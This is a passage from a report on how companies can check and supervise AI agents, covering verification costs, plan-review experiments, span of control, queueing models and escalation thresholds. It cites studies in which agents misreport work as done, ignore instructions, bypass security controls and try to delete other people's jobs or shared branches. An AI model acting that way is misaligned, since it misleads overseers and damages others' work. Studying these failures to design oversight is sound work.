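The seven participants who best understood their work completed 30% of the required parts on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven whose understanding the researchers could score. This was a small group at one company, working on an assessment that normally allows several days, so the size of the gap is a weak guide to other work. Still, understanding an agent's work well enough to judge it may take a reviewer much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

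Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition" to keep checking manageable. An agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. Otherwise it keeps splitting the task until each piece suits an available check, such as an automated test. They also accept that some tasks are so short, predictable and unimportant that the procedure would take more effort than the task is worth. Splitting should work well for checking the six fixes, but it helps much less with checking whether those six were the right ones to choose.

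### Two cost curves

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the main limit on what companies can get from agents. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) They compare the cost of having an agent do task *i* with the cost of having a person verify it:

cost to automate = *H*ᵢ / (*K* × (*A* + *P*))

cost to verify = *w* × *t*ᵢ / *S*

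*H*ᵢ measures how much uncertainty the agent has to resolve to do the task, *K* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge and *P* is the firm's private knowledge. In the second formula, *w* is the verifier's wage, *t*ᵢ is the time until the true outcome becomes known, and *S* is the verifier's stock of experience.

Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating each task but doesn't change the cost of verifying it. More experience makes verification cheaper, because an expert can often foresee an outcome instead of waiting for it. But experts are scarce, and if someone with twice the experience charges three times the wage, verification costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues also expect experience to become scarcer, because agents are taking over the junior work where people gain it.

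A firm gains from automating a task if automation costs less than the human wage, and it can afford to verify the result if verification costs less than some budget *B*. These two conditions divide work into four zones. Fixing the invoice is cheap to automate and verify, which puts it in what Catalini and colleagues call the "Safe Industrial Zone". The choice of faults may fall in the "Runaway Risk Zone", where an agent does the work for almost nothing but nobody can afford to verify it. In the other two zones, agents can't yet do the work cheaply, and verification is affordable in only one of them. As computing power grows, tasks leave those two zones, and any that people can't afford to verify move into the Runaway Risk Zone. A firm still has a reason to use agents there, because it gets the output now, while any damage appears later and falls partly on other people.

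The gap between the curves widens largely because Catalini and colleagues wrote the second formula without computing power, so adding more of it can't make verification cheaper in their model. In practice, software might shorten the wait for results or help a person check faster, and they recommend investing in such tools. They are more doubtful about using AI to verify AI, because the two may share blind spots. The formulas are a good reason to spend on verification tools, but they don't show that verification must fall behind.

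The second formula can also mislead anyone planning staff time, because its verification cost combines labour with risk. Catalini and colleagues count the whole period in which an undetected error remains the verifier's responsibility. A plan whose results appear after 90 days therefore costs 90 times as much to verify as a fix whose results appear after one day, even though reading the plan doesn't take 90 times as long. In the formulas for a single agent's checking time and losses, the reading time belongs in the hours per decision (*h*). Most of the delay belongs in the loss from a missed fault (*L*), because a bad plan usually does more damage the longer it runs.

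### The case that plans are cheap to check

There is a good argument that promoting an agent to planning should make its work quicker to check. A plan for a week's work may fit on two pages, while the work itself runs to thousands of lines of code. If the reviewer removes a mistaken task from the plan, nobody has to review the code for it later. Recognising a good answer is also often easier than finding one. A school timetable with no clashes can take days to draw up but only minutes to check. An agent that has compared sixty faults and explained its choice has already done much of the searching that its reviewer would otherwise do.

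Felder and colleagues' interviews support parts of this. One participant's early attempts without a plan had produced "a huge changeset that I cannot review". That participant now barely reviewed finished code because they had already seen the design in the plan, which they also used to identify the core parts worth inspecting. Another participant skipped a section of a plan and later realised that reading it would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

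When all checking is left to the end, mistakes can be slow to trace and easy to miss. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants who got a wrong result from an agent typically scanned its whole history, then reviewed it step by step. Some overlooked the original mistake because the agent had carried on afterwards and they expected it to correct itself. A good plan also improves the work. Felder and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues of 16,991 runs by programming agents, in which appropriate plans helped agents resolve issues and poor plans were worse than none.

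This argument is strongest for plans that contain everything a reviewer needs. Anyone can spot a clash in a timetable by reading it. A developer who knows the code can probably review a plan for an agreed feature faster than the finished feature. The Monday plan is short partly because it leaves out the contracts and the fifty-four other reports, so its length is a poor guide to how long a proper check would take.

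### What people catch when they review plans

Experiments give some idea of how good these reviews are. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked through six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, with a simulated assistant that ran on GPT-3.5. Three of the assistant's six plans had faults. Some participants could edit the plans, while others had to accept them. In each group, some approved or changed every action and others let the assistant run by itself. Everyone could earn a small bonus for good plans and correct results.

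Participants mostly trusted the faulty plans. Among those who couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each one, depending on the task and group, and those who could edit were no better at telling good plans from bad. Editing helped with one faulty plan, for a currency exchange, raising the share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%. But it lowered the average quality of all three correct plans. For the alarm-setting plan, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% when the assistant then ran by itself.

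Across all tasks, 54% of results were correct when people did nothing, 53% when they only supervised the actions, 47% when they only edited the plan and 56% when they did both. These differences were not statistically reliable. Supervising the actions clearly helped on one task, a trip to Japan, where the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that broke the user's conditions. Doing both was also more mentally demanding.

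These numbers shouldn't be used as a detection rate for professional reviewers, because the model was very old by late 2026 and the participants were doing tasks for fictional people. The currency plan wrongly put two transactions into one step, when the system could carry out only one action per step, and someone who had forgotten that rule would see nothing wrong. The damage to good plans is more interesting, because the earlier formulas for losses count only the faults that a reviewer misses. A company that makes people review every plan should expect reviewers to introduce some faults too.

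Felder and colleagues tested whether presenting plans better helps. Sixteen developers, half using Claude Code and half using OpenAI's Codex, each planned two features for an unfamiliar bookmark manager, one in the agent's normal planning mode and one with a tool called Waypoint. Waypoint marks the assumptions in a plan, shows the evidence for them, lists rejected alternatives and lets people comment on individual parts. With Waypoint, developers focused more on what the software should do and how to test it. They also felt more in control and more willing to accept the result, and they spent longer reviewing.

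However, people who feel more in control do not necessarily catch more faults. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

In ordinary work, many plans get little attention. Six of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them without scrutiny. One spent under five minutes on a plan and then read the code line by line. Another habitually pressed "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or meant to inspect it later. Accepting plans on that basis is reasonable only as long as somebody reads the agent's output.

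In all these studies of plan review, a person supplied the goal. Researchers also tend to plant faults that a careful reader could find within the task. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), for example, used missing steps, unnecessary steps and steps in the wrong order. These experiments don't measure how often people notice that an agent has picked the wrong problem, which is the judgment a planner's reviewer most needs to make. A company should therefore start from a low estimate of the detection rate and raise it only if its own reviewers do better.

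### Why an approved plan still leaves work to check

A company can't check only the plan and skip the output, because agents don't reliably do what their plans describe. In He and colleagues' experiment, 235 of the 717 cases with a top-quality plan (33%) still ended in a wrong result. One of Felder and colleagues' interviewees had watched an agent explain the requirements correctly and then omit them from the code.

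Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied failures in which an agent handled a task in a way the user did not want or expect, even if it finished the task. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 such failures, which they sorted into 23 types. The most common, at 15.4%, was continuing to run without making progress. Ignoring explicit instructions made up 13.0%, departing from an agreed plan or expected course 11.5%, and reporting actions the agent hadn't taken 10.3%. One user found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged. Bad plans, including needlessly complicated ones, made up only 1.8%, and misuse of sub-agents 0.6%.

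The Reddit reports may undercount bad plans, because people post about failures they notice, and a poor choice of task may never look like a failure. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read scenarios for five of the failure types. They found no correlation between a type's share of the Reddit reports and the share of users who had experienced it.

Across the survey's 23 types of failure, participants tended to expect the ones they rated as more serious to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). These included getting around security controls, taking consequential actions without asking, and falsely reporting that work was finished. The ratings are opinions about scenarios, and nobody tested what participants would notice in practice. Still, a company that bases its checks on the complaints it receives will probably spend too much time on failures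 that are easy to see.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that when people stop watching each step, part of the verification work that seems to disappear has moved elsewhere. People depend more on permissions, activity logs, checkpoints, tests and ways to undo mistakes, and someone has to set these up, read the logs and repair the damage. A short summary from the agent can also hide the one step that mattered.

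Shi and DiFranzo looked for such controls in 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers. Forty clearly described how agents get access to tools, and 37 described monitoring records. Only six made clear where a person or rule could stop the agent, four made clear whether the validator was independent of the agent, and two made clear how to recover from a mistake. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and a company may have controls that it doesn't publish. Even so, the counts give anyone buying an agent a reason to ask for more than a log. A company that halves the time its staff spend watching an agent should also record the hours spent on whatever replaced the watching.

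### The same 25 hours, spent on plans

Suppose an agent completes 200 small items a week and a person spends six minutes checking each one, which takes 20 hours. If one item in twenty needs 30 minutes of rework, that adds five hours, for a total of 25 hours a week.

The company then lets the agent write ten plans a week, each of which determines 20 of the items. The person spends two hours reviewing each plan, or 20 hours a week, and checks only 20% of the items, which takes four hours. Reworking the two faulty items among them takes another hour. The total is still 25 hours, so a timesheet would show no change.

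About eight faulty items now go out unexamined each week, and one missed bad plan spoils 20 items. Sampling does little to catch a bad plan, because the roughly four of its items in the sample will pass if the checker asks only whether each one does what the plan required.

The value of the two-hour review depends on how many bad plans there are and how many of them it catches:

review hours per item saved = hours per plan / (share of plans that are bad × detection rate × items per plan)

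If one plan in ten is bad and the reviewer catches half of those, the answer is 2 / (0.1 × 0.5 × 20), or two hours. Checking items individually costs the same, because 20 hours of checks find ten faulty items, assuming the checker misses none. Leaving aside the time needed to put things right, either check is worth doing only if a bad item that gets out costs the company more than two hours. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

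| Assumption | Plan review hours per item saved |
|---|---|
| One plan in ten is bad, reviewer catches half, 20 items per plan | 2 |
| Reviewer catches 80% | 1.25 |
| Reviewer catches 20% | 5 |
| One plan in fifty is bad | 10 |
| Each plan determines 100 items | 0.4 |

Suppose the reviewer skims each plan for five minutes instead and catches 10% of the bad ones. The ten skims take 50 minutes a week and save two items on average. That is 25 minutes per item saved, compared with two hours, but 18 of the 20 spoiled items still get through. The decision should depend on what the extra time achieves. Going from five minutes to two hours per plan takes about 19 more hours a week and saves eight more items, or 2.4 hours for each.

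It may be cheaper to let the agent complete five of the 20 items in a plan and then have a person check whether the results are what the company wanted. If this exposes a bad plan, the company loses the work on five items instead of 20. This approach won't help if the results take months to appear or if nobody can undo the first item.

If the company promotes the agent again, to orchestrator, the person overseeing it also has to use the four hours of sampling to check whether its reports are true. Suppose ten of the 200 items it reports as finished are unfinished. A random sample of 40 has a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If only one report is false, the chance is 20%, so sampling will probably reveal repeated false reports but miss an isolated one. The person also has to choose the sample, since an orchestrator could pick only sound items. The 25 hours include no time for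 checking whether the orchestrator gave each task to a suitable agent, so the company has to add hours or take them from the plan reviews.

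## Set how many agents one person can supervise

A first estimate of the span of control is the hours a person has for oversight divided by the hours each agent needs. A person with 25 hours a week can supervise five agents that each need five. The true number is often lower, because agents don't need attention at convenient moments and each extra agent can make the others harder to supervise. Management writers worried about this second problem long before AI.

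### Counting relationships

In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to count what a manager has to keep track of. Suppose a manager has two subordinates, Ann and Ben. The manager has a direct relationship with each of them, which makes two. Ann may consult Ben and Ben may consult Ann, which Graicunas counted as two more. The manager can also talk to Ann with Ben present, or to Ben with Ann present, which brings the total to six. For *n* subordinates the count is

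relationships = *n*(2^(*n*−1) + *n* − 1)

This gives 44 relationships for four subordinates, 100 for five and 222 for six, so adding the sixth person increases the staff by 20% but more than doubles the relationships. The British management writer Lyndall Urwick used the argument to support a rule that nobody should directly supervise more than five or six people whose work interlocks.

By this count, a person with ten agents has 5,210 relationships to manage, which greatly overstates the load. Graicunas counted every possible relationship and weighted them all equally, even those that never come up. Group relationships make up 5,110 of the total. Urwick's condition about interlocking work has held up better than the formula, because the load depends on how much the agents' work overlaps. Eight agents fixing eight unrelated faults don't consult each other, so their supervisor has eight relationships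 to manage. If they all edit the same code, the supervisor may also have to think about the 28 pairs of agents whose changes could conflict.

Later researchers looked at how the span varies with the kind of work. Joan Woodward surveyed 100 manufacturing firms in south Essex in the 1950s. First-line supervisors averaged about 48 subordinates in mass production, 23 in single-item or small-batch production, and 15 in continuous-process plants such as refineries. In the early 1960s Lockheed, the aircraft and missile maker, scored management jobs on how similar the subordinates' tasks were, how far apart they worked, how complex the work was, and how much direction, coordination and planning it required. A higher score meant a smaller recommended span, and the need for direction carried the most weight. Both fit the economic models, in which the span depends on how often subordinates ask questions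 and how long each answer takes.

A supervisor may also be able to keep up with a group that is too large to supervise well. In 2001 Jody Hoffer Gittell compared nine airport departure operations at four US airlines and found that groups with fewer people per supervisor coordinated and performed better. Their supervisors had time to coach people and work alongside them. Nine sites is a small sample, but supervisors of agents face a similar choice, because someone who answers questions all day has no time to improve the standing instructions that would prevent those questions.

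### Fan-out

Researchers who studied people controlling several robots needed a number they could measure. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University proposed one based on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. The number of robots that one person can keep going is called fan-out:

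fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The "+ 1" counts the robot the person is dealing with while the others run alone. A coding agent that works alone for 30 minutes and then needs 2.5 minutes of help has a fan-out of 30 / 2.5 + 1, or 13.

Neglect time is harder to measure for a coding agent than this suggests. An agent that stops when it gets stuck loses only its own time, but one that continues in the wrong direction also produces work that somebody has to undo. Its neglect time therefore ends when it goes wrong, which may be long before it asks for help.

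Mary Cummings, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues noticed another problem. The formula assumes that the person turns to each robot the moment it needs help. They added the time that a robot spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the coding agent waits five minutes for each answer, its fan-out drops from 13 to five. A robot may wait because the person needs time to remember what it was doing, because other robots are ahead of it, or because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help. In 2008 Cummings and Paul Mitchell applied the correction for waiting to an experiment in which operators supervised simulated drones, and the estimated capacity fell by up to 67%. Most of the waiting occurred because operators didn't notice that a drone needed them. Even when the drones were most automated, acting unless the operator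 objected, the estimate fell by 36%. A developer with a dozen agents open has much the same difficulty, because an agent that has gone wrong can look just like one that is working well.

Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had tested larger numbers in 2007. They asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect simulated missiles in flight to new targets, with 8, 12 or 16 missiles at a time. With 16, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with studies of air traffic controllers, who did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. They also found that performance fell once people were busy more than about 70% of the time.

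The limit of between 12 and 16 missiles probably doesn't carry over to coding agents. The missiles were all alike and mostly flew themselves, whereas each question from a coding agent may be about a different problem. The 70% threshold is more useful, because a company can apply it to any kind of work once it knows how long the work takes. It still comes from a simulation of one military task, so it is best treated as a warning level.

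### Ten agents and one queue

The corrected formula can't give a span by itself, because the waiting time depends on how many agents there are. Queueing theory can estimate it. Suppose one person supervises ten agents, each of which asks a question every 30 minutes on average, and each question takes 2.5 minutes of attention. The agents ask 20 questions an hour, which take 50 minutes to answer, so the person's load is 50/60, or 83%. In the simplest queueing model,

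average time from question to answer = answering time / (1 − load)

This gives an average of 2.5 / (1 − 0.833) = 15 minutes, of which the agent spends 12.5 waiting for its turn. With 11 agents, the average rises to 30 minutes. With 12, the load reaches 100% and the queue has no stable length.

A person with ten free minutes in every hour still keeps agents waiting so long because those minutes come when no agent has a question, and the person can't save them for later. When four questions arrive together, the last has to wait for the other three, and more may arrive in the meantime.

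The model assumes that questions arrive at random, and that the time each one takes varies a lot, with many short ones and a few long ones. It also assumes that the person answers them in order and does nothing else. Finally, questions keep coming at the same rate however many agents are already waiting. That is reasonable if a blocked agent starts another task, but many agents simply stop until they get an answer, and a stopped agent asks nothing new. If each agent works for 30 minutes after every answer and then stops, the results are much milder:

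| Agents | Load, simplest model | Minutes to an answer | Load if agents stop and wait | Minutes to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 4 | 37% | 3 |
| 8 | 67% | 8 | 58% | 5 |
| 10 | 83% | 15 | 70% | 6 |
| 12 | 100% | no limit | 80% | 7 |
| 20 | over 100% | no limit | 99% | 20 |

If agents stop work while they wait for an answer, the queue can't grow forever, but each extra agent adds less work. Sixteen agents do as much work as 11.3 agents that never wait, and twenty do as much as 11.9. The limit is 12, however many agents are added, because the person can answer only 24 questions an hour. An orchestrator that settles some questions before they reach the person would raise that limit.

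The wait also depends on how much the questions vary in length. In the simplest model with ten agents, if every question took exactly 2.5 minutes, an answer would arrive after about nine minutes instead of 15. If nine questions in ten took one minute and the tenth took 16, the average would still be 2.5 minutes and the load would still be 83%. But an answer would take 29 minutes, because short questions would get stuck behind the long ones.

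This affects planners, which ask less often but need longer answers. Suppose the company promotes all ten agents to planning, and each now asks a question every five hours that takes the supervisor 25 minutes to answer. The load is again 83%, but the average time to an answer is now two and a half hours. Whether the delay matters depends on what the agents can do while they wait.

The calculation so far covers only the time the person spends answering questions. Each agent's questions take five minutes an hour, and a person who is busy no more than 70% of the time has 42 minutes an hour for them, enough for eight agents. Now suppose each agent also finishes a piece of work every two hours, and the person spends 12 minutes checking it. This adds six minutes an hour per agent, so 42 minutes is enough for only three agents (42 / 11 = 3.8). A company that counted only questions would give this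 person more than twice as many agents as they have time to supervise.

Supervisors can hide an overload by answering faster. Someone with 12 agents who cuts each answer from 2.5 minutes to two brings their load down from 100% to 80% and the time to an answer down to ten minutes. The queue now looks healthy, but each question gets less thought. Anyone monitoring waiting times should therefore also check how long supervisors spend on each case, which is likely to shrink when they are busy or tired.

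### What happened at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the total working time of the company's agents first exceeded that of its employees in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees were directing in interactive sessions worked six hours for every employee hour, not counting agents that run without anyone directing them. The study combines employment records, logs of AI use, staff surveys, calendars and internal messages with 17 in-depth interviews, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

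An employee who supervises six agents has at most ten minutes for each hour of agent work, about as much as the researchers at OpenAI have. In the example above, questions take five minutes per agent hour, and questions and checks together take 11.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce.

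They also worked out how long employees would need just to read what their agents write. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, sets out the calculation, which counts 0.75 words per token (the unit of text that a model produces) and a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
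| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At that speed, 424 hours of reading is about 6.4 million words. A week has only 168 hours, so one engineer couldn't read it all. An engineer who read for ten hours a week would see 2.4% of the output.

Employees responded by spending more of their sessions on what the study calls "meta-work", which includes building tools to see what agents are doing, writing standing instructions and specifications, and arranging for agents to review each other. 华尔街见闻 reports that this rose from about 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Infrastructure staff had the highest share of any group, at 29%. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports the 22% as a share of employees' time, but it is a share of their sessions with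 Claude. It excludes time spent thinking, reading or in meetings, so it can't be used to estimate oversight hours.

In a staff survey in April 2026, 20% said their work had shifted from doing tasks to managing several Claudes, according to *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), from the Chinese portal 凤凰网. One engineer compared it to looking after children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Hochstein links this to an older idea in automation research, that a good team member needs some sense of what its colleagues are busy with before it interrupts them. In the queue above, the person answers questions in the order they arrive. If agents can't indicate which questions are urgent, the person also has to spend time opening each one to find out.

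Other firms can infer little from these figures, because Anthropic makes the agents, encourages staff to use them for everything and employs many people who are good at using them. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers quoted in the Guardian also questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, because the company was about to sell shares to the public.

The 80% figure also includes nights, so it can overstate how busy supervisors are. An agent that works for three hours, asks a question at six in the evening and gets an answer at nine the next morning has spent 83% of the session waiting, though its supervisor may have had a quiet day. In the queue above, with agents that stop and wait, one person would have to supervise about 60 agents before waiting took up 80% of the agents' time. Much of the waiting is more likely to come from long pauses when the person is asleep, in a meeting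 or working on something else.

Idle agents may not be a problem. Hochstein notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle employee still draws a salary, but a waiting agent uses hardly any computing power. A company that widened spans to keep its agents busy would save little computing power and use up more of its supervisors' limited attention.

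People don't need to read everything agents write. Much of it is intermediate work, and managers of people don't read every email their staff send. The reading hours are more useful for estimating the most a team could have reviewed. If an engineering team's agents produce 424 hours of reading per person per week, the team can't have examined more than a small part of it, whatever the approval records show. It then matters whether the team examined the right part.

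There is less detail about other companies. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported that their companies were hiring less but had laid off few people, and that AI was often most useful where a company had redesigned jobs to suit it. The companies were all Anthropic's customers, and interviews are a poor way to measure how many agents a person can supervise. Still, the interviews suggest that a company shouldn't expect to add agents to existing jobs without changing anything else. If companies also hire fewer people while their agents do more, the number of agents per person will rise without anyone choosing it.

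### When output doubles and review doesn't

Records from one software company show what can happen to checking as output grows. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told developers to double their output within a year with the help of AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from January 2024 to April 2026. (This is a different team from the one that tested people editing an assistant's plans.)

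The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. He and colleagues attribute at least a 1.5-fold rise to developers' use of AI, but can't tell how much of the remaining increase AI caused.

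The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped mainly by using automated reviewers:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

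For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 in April 2026, so these percentages alone don't show how much the counts changed. The number on which a reviewer wrote a comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if overloaded reviewers were giving each pull request less time, but they may have read carefully before approving without comment, and an automated reviewer may already have raised the points they would have made.

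Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, falling slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. According to 华尔街见闻, Wilmers and colleagues compared agent-written and handwritten code at Anthropic, by the same employee in the same month and directory, and found no significant difference in how much of it was deleted or reversed within 90 days.

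If human review had been catching many serious faults, and nothing had replaced it, cutting it back should have let more faults through and led to more reversals. The flat rate is fair evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is much weaker evidence that review kept up, because better code and worse review can produce the same result. In the notation used earlier, the share of changes that end up as undetected faults is *f* × (1 − *c* × *d*). Suppose 10% of changes are faulty and reviewers find 60% of the faults, so 4% of changes go out with a fault. If better agents halve the faults to 5% and reviewers now find only 20% of them, 4% of changes still go out with a fault. The company would not notice the difference until it gave the agents harder work. If that brought the share of faulty changes back to 10%, 8% of changes would go out with a fault, twice as many as before.

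The automated reviewers may also have done the job well. The company can't tell from reversal rates whether they did or the code needed less review, and the number of people it needs depends on which is true.

Counting reversals also misses some faults. A fault leads to a reversal only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. If other code already depends on the change, a developer is more likely to write a fix. At the company they studied, He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without records of the original fault reports, they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code. They also warn that reversals can miss incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The test at Anthropic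 is a closer comparison and covers a longer period, but the two kinds of code would still look alike if people had stopped reviewing both properly.

For a planner, a stable reversal rate means even less, because nobody has a reason to reverse a well-built feature that no customer wants.

The time that careful review takes is a better sign of strain. Among pull requests that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging before the surge, and at least 114 hours at its worst. The figure was still about 73 hours in 2026. The time for all pull requests also rose, but it recovered because so many no longer went through careful human review. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, to decide in advance which changes may go out without human review, and to track the code that nobody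 reads. A company that does this before giving each person more agents can see whether the extra agents are taking up spare time or replacing review.

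## Decide which cases an agent must bring to a person

If people can't review everything an agent does, the company has to choose which cases reach them. Managers faced this choice long before AI. In *Shop Management*, the engineer Frederick Taylor described the head of a large business "fairly swamped at his desk" by letters and reports, all of which he thought he should initial. Taylor wanted managers to receive only short summaries, in which an assistant had marked anything unusually good or bad. In this approach, which became known as management by exception, subordinates handle whatever goes to plan and the manager deals with the rest.

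### Four ways to involve a person

The most cautious arrangement is for a person to approve every action. *Automation Management Strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred automation that can't act without their consent, mainly because they wanted to stay in control. But they were more willing to let the automation act first when they had a heavy workload, thought the task mattered less or were short of time, as someone who supervises ten agents is for most of the day.

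A company can instead list the kinds of action that need approval, such as refunds above $100 or anything that deletes data. A list works even when the agent doesn't realise an action is risky. However, the same command can be safe in one place and harmful in another. For example, Gomes and McPeak note in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a command that runs a script is only as safe as the script. Their company, Cursor, makes a coding tool that combines lists with an AI reviewer. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption.

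The company can also let the agent decide when to ask a person. The agent can then take context into account, but this works only if it recognises which cases are exceptions.

Finally, a person can review a batch of decisions afterwards, at a time that suits them. Agents don't have to queue for answers, and the reviewer may notice that several fixes share one wrong assumption. But this review comes too late for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

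These methods can be combined. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that can read files freely and edit files inside the project, because the developer can restore the old versions. An AI check examines most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and go to a person.

### When a question is worth a person's time

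Asking a person is worthwhile if it saves more than it costs. Let *p* be the chance that the agent is wrong, *L* the loss if the mistake gets through, *d* the person's detection rate and *c* the cost of their time. The agent should escalate when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

or, put as a threshold for the chance of error, when

*p* > *c* / (*L* × *d*)

Suppose a review takes a developer 12 minutes and costs $15, at $75 an hour, and the developer finds 80% of mistakes. If a mistake would cost $1,000, review saves an average of $800 when the agent is wrong, so the agent should escalate when its chance of being wrong is above 15 / 800, or 1.9%. If a mistake would cost $50,000, the threshold is 0.04%, or about one in 2,700.

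*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for a reviewer who is always right, which makes the threshold *c* / *L*. A reviewer who misses faults saves the company less, so including the detection rate raises the threshold, and fewer cases are worth sending to worse reviewers. But when the possible loss is $50,000, the company should find a better reviewer or forbid the action.

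The cost *c* should also include any delay while the agent waits, and any damage from reviewers who change good work.

In the first example from the booking company, the rule supports reviewing every decision the planner makes but not every fix the worker makes. Checking a fix takes 12 minutes and catches 80% of faults, and a missed fault wastes two hours, so the threshold is 0.2 / (2 × 0.8), or 12.5%. Only 5% of the fixes are faulty, so checking them all would take more time than it saves. Reviewing a planning decision takes two hours and catches half of the bad ones, but a missed one wastes 40 hours, so the threshold is 2 / (40 × 0.5), or 10%. Since 20% of planning decisions are bad, they are all worth reviewing.

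The plan takes ten times as long to review and the reviewer misses more, which would make its threshold 16 times as high as the fix's if the losses were equal. But the plan's loss is 20 times as large, so its threshold is slightly lower. Bad plans also often cost more than the wasted work. If the wrong choice of faults loses a $50,000 contract, the threshold falls to 150 / (50,000 × 0.5), or 0.6%. Planning decisions usually have lower thresholds because the possible loss tends to grow faster than the cost of review. Some are exceptions, such as which of two small faults to fix first, and the agent can make those decisions without asking a person.

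The chance that a plan is wrong is also harder to estimate. The company gets its feedback late, sees only five planning decisions a week, compared with 100 fixes, and never finds out what a different choice would have achieved. With the contract at stake, a 0.3% chance of error would be below the threshold and a 3% chance well above it. Over three months, or 65 decisions, the company would expect roughly zero bad decisions at the lower rate and two at the higher. Even if it recognised every bad decision, it would struggle to tell which rate it was facing.

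### The exception the agent doesn't recognise

When the agent decides whether to ask, it relies on its own estimate of *p*, its chance of error. An agent that underestimates *p* by five percentage points will act alone until the true chance reaches 6.9%, when the right threshold is 1.9%. The worst case is an agent that sees nothing to ask about. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, guessed that the user meant the job with the closest name, and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's. Another agent, told to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), guessed that this included the branches in the shared copy and tried to delete those too.

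DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well eight models decide when to escalate a case to a person. Each model predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then either acted on its prediction or escalated the case. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. The researchers also gave the models the usual accuracy of such predictions and calculated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, and it could not be predicted from a model's size or family. A company that replaces one model with another could therefore change how many cases its staff receive, even if its escalation rules stay the same.

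Instructions helped some models. When a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of escalating, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time by default, 76% when the researchers told it the penalties, and 87% when it also reasoned for longer. A small model that they trained to work out the expected penalty was right almost every time, as long as the prompt stated how accurate its predictions were. Without that figure, it made one up and was right about 84% of the time. It is easy to teach a model to weigh the penalties, but an agent at work isn't told how likely it is to be wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a similar problem for a weaker model that consults a stronger one. It derives a threshold for asking, but how well the method works depends on how well the weaker model estimates its own chance of success.

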